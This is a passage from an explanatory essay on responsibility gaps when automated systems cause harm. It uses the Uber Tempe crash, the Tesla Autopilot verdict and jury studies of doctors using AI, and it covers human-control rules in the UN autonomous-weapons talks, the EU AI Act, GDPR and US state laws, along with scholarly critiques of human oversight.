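- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for a wrong. For example, an automated car causes an avoidable crash that no driver, programmer or regulator could individually have predicted or prevented.
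- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their actions to one another. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis.
- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. Some American states hired private contractors to build systems for allocating welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.
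- **Active responsibility:** people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that protecting users' privacy is somebody else's job.

Large organisations had gaps in responsibility long before AI, because many people each contribute a little to a decision. AI adds more contributors, such as data suppliers and software firms, and makes the decision harder to explain.

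The distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem may not fix the others. A law that makes the manufacturer pay for every crash would compensate victims but would not help the doctor explain her diagnosis. Software that explains its answers might help her, but it would not make the manager care about privacy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that one legal or technical fix will be enough.

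### The moral crumple zone

People can also respond to a gap by blaming the wrong person. The front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation, despite typically having had only limited control over what went wrong.

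One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators estimated it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

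Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

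The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had found the software fault. The technicians also had no sign of the fault except patients' complaints of pain. She concludes that crumple zones are most likely just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly.

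### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

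| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, but did not predict that she would cross the car's path. |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before acting. |
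| About 1 | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the software began a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel. |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

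Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning when the pause began. Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake. If braking within the limit could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 mph within Uber's braking limits. It had about 48 metres left when the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, but only about 22 metres when the software recognised the emergency. If the software had correctly predicted her path when it classified her as a bicycle, the car could have stopped in time.

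The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two companies' systems were incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well the system would have worked, but the NTSB agreed that switching it off had removed a layer of protection.

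Uber had also stopped using a second operator in its test cars less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019). The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. It could check recordings of its operators at the wheel but rarely did.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

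Days after the crash, before investigators had established any of this, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, as Elish records. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company criminally. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

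The moral crumple zone only partly fits this case. The operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes because their instruments misled them, whereas Uber's operator could have prevented the crash by doing her job, so she deserved some blame. But people watching reliable automation predictably stop paying attention, and she had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber gave one person a task that people do badly, seldom checked how she did it, and removed two of the protections that could have made her lapse harmless. It was unfair that only she received a criminal punishment for a failure she shared with the company.

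There was also no culpability gap, since the operator and Uber's managers could all have acted differently. Uber failed mainly in active responsibility, because nobody there took on the job of making sure an operator's distraction would not lead to a death.

### The Tesla verdict

A civil jury can divide fault by percentages, which a criminal court usually can't do. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot software on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went past a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

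In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee 67%. According to a July 2026 report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), the award against Tesla was about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages. The jury assigned most of the fault to the nearest person, but more than four-fifths of the money Tesla owed was meant to punish its own conduct and deter others.

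The award may still be reduced or overturned. The trial court left it in place, and the case went to a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the award, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that Florida law requires this limit and that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. With compensation of $43 million, the limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million.

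McGee and Uber's operator were both distracted by a phone while software drove the car. Their cases ended differently partly because Uber settled, so no jury decided how much of the fault was the company's. The comparison also shows that courts can hold a driver responsible for looking away and still hold the company responsible for the same crash if it should have expected the driver to do so.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

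Experiments with potential jurors suggest that doctors face a similar problem. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted advice to give standard care, but they showed no similar leniency towards one who rejected advice to give unusual care and gave standard care instead.

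In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told 1,334 people about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who answered no.

| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
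| The AI system missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI system found it | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged a radiologist who missed a problem more harshly when the AI system had found it. When the system had also missed it, they were not clearly more lenient than when no AI was used. A radiologist could conclude that it is safest to follow every alert, or to avoid AI so that there is no record of an ignored alert.

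Suppose a radiologist working without AI misses ten brain bleeds over a career, and every patient sues. At the rates in the experiment, the radiologist would lose about 5.6 of the ten cases. Suppose an AI system would have flagged seven of those bleeds. If the radiologist acts on five of the alerts, the remaining cases involve two ignored alerts and three bleeds that both the radiologist and the AI missed, and the radiologist would lose about 3 of them. If the radiologist ignores all seven alerts, the number of lost cases rises to about 6.6. Avoiding AI therefore protects only a radiologist who would ignore nearly all of its correct alerts.

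The stronger incentive is to follow the machine. Acting on a false alarm seldom leads to a lawsuit, so the radiologist has little to lose by ordering another scan, but the patient has to undergo it. This pressure would lead doctors to reject fewer correct alerts and accept more wrong ones. Real juries hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together, so the actual effect may be smaller. But believing that juries think this way is enough to change what doctors do.

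### Is there a special gap?

Some philosophers think the worry that AI will leave nobody to blame is exaggerated. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took proper care. Society accepts that nobody is to blame, provided engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, so a gap in blame would remain but would not be a moral problem.

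Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable, but object that this view assumes, without showing, that the standard of proper care is settled. Engineers know from long experience what proper care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for a system that several companies build and users keep influencing. The objection is a good one for new systems but should weaken as experience accumulates. Mammography programs, for example, can now draw on large trials, so a hospital can say fairly precisely what careful use involves.

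Other sceptics question the concept itself. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* challenges pessimists to say more clearly when gaps occur and why they are worrying. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that much of the debate repeats an older disagreement about how much responsibility depends on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If so, learning more about the technology will not settle that disagreement.

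### Answering without being at fault

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose to fill the gap with "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing volunteers in advance to be responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This guarantees that someone is responsible. But if the volunteer could not have prevented a particular killing, punishing them seems unfair in the way Sparrow wanted to avoid, even though they volunteered.

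In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Maximilian Kiener argues that a person can owe others an answer for a harm without having been at fault. The law has a similar idea, strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for harm from a dangerous activity even if it took every precaution. A familiar example from moral philosophy is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child darting into the road. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be strange for the driver to walk away as a bystander might. The child's parents can reasonably expect the driver to face them, explain what happened and express regret.

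Strict answerability helps fill the accountability gap because it gives the victim someone to turn to. But it doesn't supply a culprit, so it would not satisfy someone who thinks, as Sparrow does, that a war crime requires somebody to punish. It could also create a new kind of crumple zone if companies made only their most junior employees answerable. To prevent this, the duty has to fall on people with real authority over how the system is used, including managers and suppliers.

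These positions have different consequences for a professional who signs off AI work. Suppose a radiologist signs a report that an AI system drafted, and the report misses a tumour.

| Position | What it implies for the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Matthias | The signature creates responsibility only if the radiologist could realistically have checked the report. |
| Sparrow's argument, extended to medicine | If nobody could fairly take responsibility for such errors, the hospital should not have used the system. |
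| Elish | Before blaming the radiologist, investigators should examine the software, the workload and the managers' decisions. |
| Simpson and Müller | If everyone took proper care and the risk was low and fairly shared, nobody is to blame. |
| Champagne and Tonkens | A radiologist who knowingly accepted responsibility in advance has to bear it, even for an error they could not have caught. |
| Kiener | The radiologist may owe the patient an explanation and help, even if the error was not their fault. |

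Medicine may also need to share responsibility more widely, as *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes. A reasonable arrangement would combine this with Kiener's distinction. The radiologist would answer to the patient but be to blame only for missing what a careful radiologist could have caught in the time available. The hospital would answer for the workload, and the supplier for faults it knew about or should have found.

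To explain to the patient what went wrong, and not only apologise, the radiologist needs the original images, a record of what the software marked, and someone at the supplier who is obliged to answer questions.

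## How treaties and laws require human control

Few AI suppliers will promise to answer a patient's questions about a missed tumour unless a law or contract requires it. Legislators have begun to require human control of AI in credit, hiring and medical care. Diplomats have spent more than ten years trying to agree on a similar requirement for weapons, and they have fought over nearly every word because the wording affects which weapons their armies could still use.

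### The weapons draft of December 2025

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft called the rolling text.

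The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under its central clause, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of such weapons comply with international law. "Context-appropriate" leaves the amount of control open, so a missile defence on a ship might need less than a drone over a town. States should ensure this control through five measures:

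- **Responsible command:** the weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and takes ethical considerations into account.
- **Limited effects:** the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control what the weapon does, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- **Stable mission:** the system can't significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, even by learning as it goes.
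- **Deactivation:** people can switch the weapon off in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- **Confinement:** the weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Suppose a commander sends a group of drones to destroy tanks in a five-kilometre square for two hours, with a limit of three attacks. If the software mistakes tractors for tanks, then of these limits, only the one on attacks will stop the drones from hitting every tractor in the square.

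Of the two conditions for meaningful control, responsible command mainly supports tracing. The other measures support tracking by limiting the weapon to circumstances where people can predict how it will respond and by preventing it from changing the goals the commander set.

The draft prohibits using a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. The five measures are weaker, since states only "should" take them, "inter alia" (among other things). A state that dropped one could argue that it ensured control in some other way. The measures also let one human decision cover several attacks, whereas Article 36 had asked in 2013 for control over each attack.

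The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reports that the chair moved the clause on human control from the draft's section on existing law to its section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move made it easier to read human control as a new duty, which some governments were determined to avoid.

### What the September 2026 report left out

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then more than 70 states had supported the draft elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged governments to adopt the text as it stood or strengthen it, but in the last week several governments demanded cuts to it.

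*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), compares the report with the chair's June 2026 draft, which still contained the December clauses in the table below.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Clause deleted |
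| Making or acquiring weapons that can't be used lawfully | States refrain, with narrow exceptions | Clause deleted |
| Number of engagements | States should limit it | Limit deleted |
| New review after significant modifications | States should carry one out | Clause deleted |
| Change of mission by the system | Needs human intervention | Accounts conflict |

The last row is uncertain. The magazine lists that measure as deleted, but some version may have survived, because Turkey referred to it hours before the report was due for adoption. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey understood "paragraph 36D" to allow a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a person had authorised.

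Israel objected to the clause on anticipating effects. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, and doesn't require anyone to foresee what the weapon itself will do. The United States considered the clause redundant. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text and no delegation had questioned it. The clause required only as much anticipation as the laws of war already do, though Israel's objection would be a good one if the clause had demanded perfect foresight.

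The June draft had also asked states to ensure that they could adequately predict, trace and explain what their weapons did. Russia, India and Israel said some of these terms were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, describing traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behavior. The terms do not appear in the final report. Investigators used such records to reconstruct the last six seconds before the Uber crash in Tempe. Without them, it would be much harder to find out who was responsible for an unlawful strike.

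Much remained in the report. In den Bosch told governments a week later that it included a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons, along with measures on accountability. In the same transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations because a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the report as the basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch also called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

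The definition of the weapons also changed, and in some ways became broader. It now covers a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that is "capable of" finding and attacking a target without human intervention. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that a sensor in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could feed data to one. But the chair also recorded an understanding that seems to exclude some weapons. A weapon sent against a particular enemy formation that staff have already identified may fall outside the definition, while a weapon sent to find any tank in the area falls within it.

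### Why the order of the words mattered

Negotiators spent much of the final week on whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". In 2025, Pakistan had explained judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether feasible precautions have been taken. It had explained control as the practical ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target.

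In the new word order, "human" describes only the judgement. Portugal and Pakistan opposed the change because it could allow a machine to exercise the control. The United Kingdom supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that armed forces need. Israel said that the old phrase could suggest continuous human control while a weapon operates. Greece accepted the new order, saying that the rest of the text made clear that people exercise the control. These exchanges come from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

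Singapore objected to a related proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. An air defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, which is too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, avoided this difficulty by telling the experts that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself. It said people must instead be able to anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. An air defence system can meet that standard if its users restrict where it operates and what it may shoot at. The ICRC insisted that such restrictions can't be optional, while Canada said they were not obligations that must all be met together and should depend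 on the context.

### "Appropriate" and "meaningful"

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department deliberately left the word "control" out of this standard. In a 2018 paper for the weapons talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level varies between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, and that a person can exercise judgement without controlling the weapon by hand.

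The directive also normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. Some kinds of weapon are exempt, including supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. These rules constrain the department, but it can rewrite them when it likes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, adds that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a more basic gap, the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

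The difference between the phrases becomes clear when a drone loses contact with its base. For example, a commander might send a drone on a six-hour search for military vehicles and lose the link after the first hour.

| Standard | What it would require in this case |
|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment (US directive) | The commander's decision at launch may be enough, if the commander weighed the risk of a lost link. |
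| Control over effects (ICRC) | The limits set before launch must still keep the drone's effects within the law for the other five hours. |
| Meaningful control over individual attacks (Article 36) | The drone must not start a new attack, because nobody can assess it. |

The word "appropriate" gives the United States room to field weapons that choose their own targets, and its own officials decide what is appropriate. The phrase "meaningful human control" gives campaigners a standard that a weapon can fail even if its owner followed every internal procedure. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. The ICRC also uses the phrase, but for control over the use of force, which is easier to reconcile with its view that nobody needs to steer the weapon directly.

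The terms "meaningful" and "appropriate" both need criteria, and campaigners have been more willing to propose them. The research service of the German Bundestag, in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), groups the proposed criteria under understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervention and attribution of responsibility. A military reviewer could check a weapon against those headings. The compromise wording of September 2026, "control and human judgement", keeps the campaigners' word "control" but is closer to the American position because it requires only the judgement to be human.

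### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. States that wanted a treaty asked for a mandate to negotiate one but did not get it. The conference ended on 21 November by giving the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. According to the legal news site Jurist, governments will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after it is drafted.

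The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It told the preparatory meeting in September that human control was important for complying with the law, but it wanted each state to choose the form of that control.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down.

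Leaving the text's legal force undecided may make drafting easier, because a government can accept stricter wording if it still expects to keep the text voluntary. But the same governments will have a veto in 2028. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but it would bind only those that joined. Russia has said that moving the talks to another forum would be counterproductive.

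The United States and China, the two largest military powers, have also discussed human control of military AI directly. After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported, however, that no written statement included this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

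### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, but it does not apply to military systems. High-risk AI includes software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and many medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the customer to carry out. Article 26 requires the customer, whom the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

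Article 14 requires the system to give those people five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The invented sepsis alarm illustrates each one.

| Ability | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | The medical director knows that the supplier trained the alarm only on adults. Staff notice if the pages suddenly stop. |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A nurse remembers that a silent alarm doesn't prove that a patient is well. |
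| Interpret the output correctly | The nurse knows whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of sepsis or only a high rank among patients. |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | A doctor can withhold antibiotics despite a page, or treat a patient the alarm has missed. |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Staff can switch the alarm off without also losing the ordinary heart monitors. |

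For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition on street cameras, the Act also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which include many of the most serious uses.

Article 14 fits the tracing condition fairly well, since it requires people who understand the system and have authority over it. But it describes the abilities these people need without setting a standard for how well they use them. The experiments with doctors suggest that a reviewer who can override every answer might still miss most of the wrong ones. The Act also does not specify how much time a reviewer must have.

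The duty on automation bias is especially hard to enforce. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, although much of the bias comes from the conditions in which a deployer's staff work. They also question whether awareness is enough, and the trial of doctors trained in AI supports that doubt. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on the bias, and both provider and deployer to be held accountable.

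None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A sepsis alarm sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

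### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a European law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

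Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee just signs whatever the computer recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. On this reading, the Cigna doctors' signatures would not have taken the refusals outside Article 22 if the law had covered them.

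In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide how the law applies when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained its scoring in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

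The court ruled on 7 December 2023 that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refuse almost every consumer loan application when the score is bad enough. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant might never get an explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had not decided anything and the lender could say it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

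The judges therefore looked at how much the score influenced the outcome, regardless of who signed the letter. This resembles the tracking condition, because a clerk who refuses nearly everyone with a low score is not letting applicants' other circumstances affect the result. But the court set no threshold for that influence. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants clearly draws strongly on the score. If its clerks check each applicant's income and savings and refuse 60, it is much less certain that the bank does so. A bank also has some reason to make its reviewers look independent.

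### Decisions reserved for licensed professionals

Some American states have taken a more direct route by reserving a decision or a service for a licensed person.

California's Senate Bill 1120 has applied to state-regulated health plans and insurers since 1 January 2025. Software may help process claims, but it may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that the care is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers also may not let the software rely only on data about groups of patients, as critics said naviHealth's predictions did.

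Under these rules, a doctor could not lawfully refuse a batch of claims without opening the files. But the law sets no minimum reading time, so a regulator would have to work out from the insurer's records whether anyone had really considered the claims. The rules generally don't cover health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Therapists can use it for scheduling and notes, but they need a client's written consent before using it on recorded or transcribed sessions. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counselling,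 peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a chatbot marketed as a wellness companion may be hard to classify.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so both acts stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

### Green's objection

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green thinks many laws requiring human oversight make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they follow bad advice from software, reject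 good advice and can't reliably tell the two apart. In his view, the policies therefore give governments a reason to adopt faulty software by making it look safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency buys software that gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong. If its officials catch 30% of those errors and change no correct decisions, 350 people still receive a wrong decision that an official has approved. The agency has nonetheless complied in every case with a rule that requires only a competent official with the power to override.

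The burden of proof now often falls on people harmed by an algorithm, who may not even know that software was involved. Green would shift it to the agency that wants to use the algorithm. The agency would first have to justify giving the algorithm a role in that kind of decision. If it proposed human oversight as a safeguard, it would also need evidence that people can provide that oversight. It could use the algorithm only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved its case.

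One objection is that officials working without software also make mistakes, so the proposal could keep a worse process in place while an agency gathers its evidence. This objection supports comparing the two processes in a limited trial, as the breast screening programmes did, but it doesn't justify assuming that oversight works.

Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence but think lawmakers can set standards for oversight and test whether people meet them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues propose that an overseer needs enough causal power over the system, suitable access to information, self-control and fitting intentions. An inspector could check for each of these. The Cigna doctors had the power but lacked the information, and a tired reviewer may lack self-control.

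Markus Langer, Baum and Nadine Schlicker, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024), add a way to measure performance. They use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. It separates how well a reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones, called sensitivity, from how readily the reviewer objects. The standard formula is

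sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer flags, F is the share of right answers flagged by mistake, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who flags 50% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones has a sensitivity of 0 − (−2.05), or 2.05. A second reviewer, who flags 70% of the wrong answers and 6.3% of the right ones, has the same sensitivity: 0.52 − (−1.53), or 2.05. The two are equally good at telling right answers from wrong, but the second objects more often, so an inspector who counted only the errors caught would prefer the second. Instructions can change how readily people object, but raising their sensitivity usually takes better information, more time or more training.

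Such tests would give regulators a way to enforce the word "effectively" in Article 14 and supply some of the evidence that Green wants. They can't replace his other demand, because even if a test shows that officials catch most of the errors in a program that predicts which families will neglect their children, citizens may still decide that the state should not score families at all.

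## The case for augmenting rather than replacing professionals

Green asks public agencies to justify giving an algorithm any part in a decision. As AI improves, hospitals and courts also have to consider whether to keep the professional. Augmentation means that a professional decides with AI help, while replacement means that the AI system decides the case. People defend augmentation for at least five reasons, and better AI would undermine only some of them.

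### Sixty years of the idea

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he proposed leaving such work to computers while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. He did not expect this partnership to last forever, because he thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, perhaps in 10 years or perhaps in 500.

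The engineer Douglas Engelbart argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that people think with the help of language, tools, methods and training, so improving any of these can make them better at solving complex problems. He showed the reverse effect by tying a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower and less legible. Licklider and Engelbart both wanted to make people more capable, but neither claimed that letting a machine decide would be wrong.

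In 2018 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted the term "augmented intelligence" for AI designed to assist people rather than replace them. In *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), the law professor Frank Pasquale proposed a rule that AI should complement professionals, not replace them, though he would still let machines take over dangerous or degrading work. The AMA represents doctors and so has an interest in keeping them employed, which is a good reason to examine each argument for augmentation separately.

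### Better decisions

The most common argument is that a professional with AI makes better decisions than AI alone. It assumes that the professional and the system make different mistakes, and that the professional can tell when the system is wrong. The first assumption is often true, but the second was already doubtful long before modern AI.

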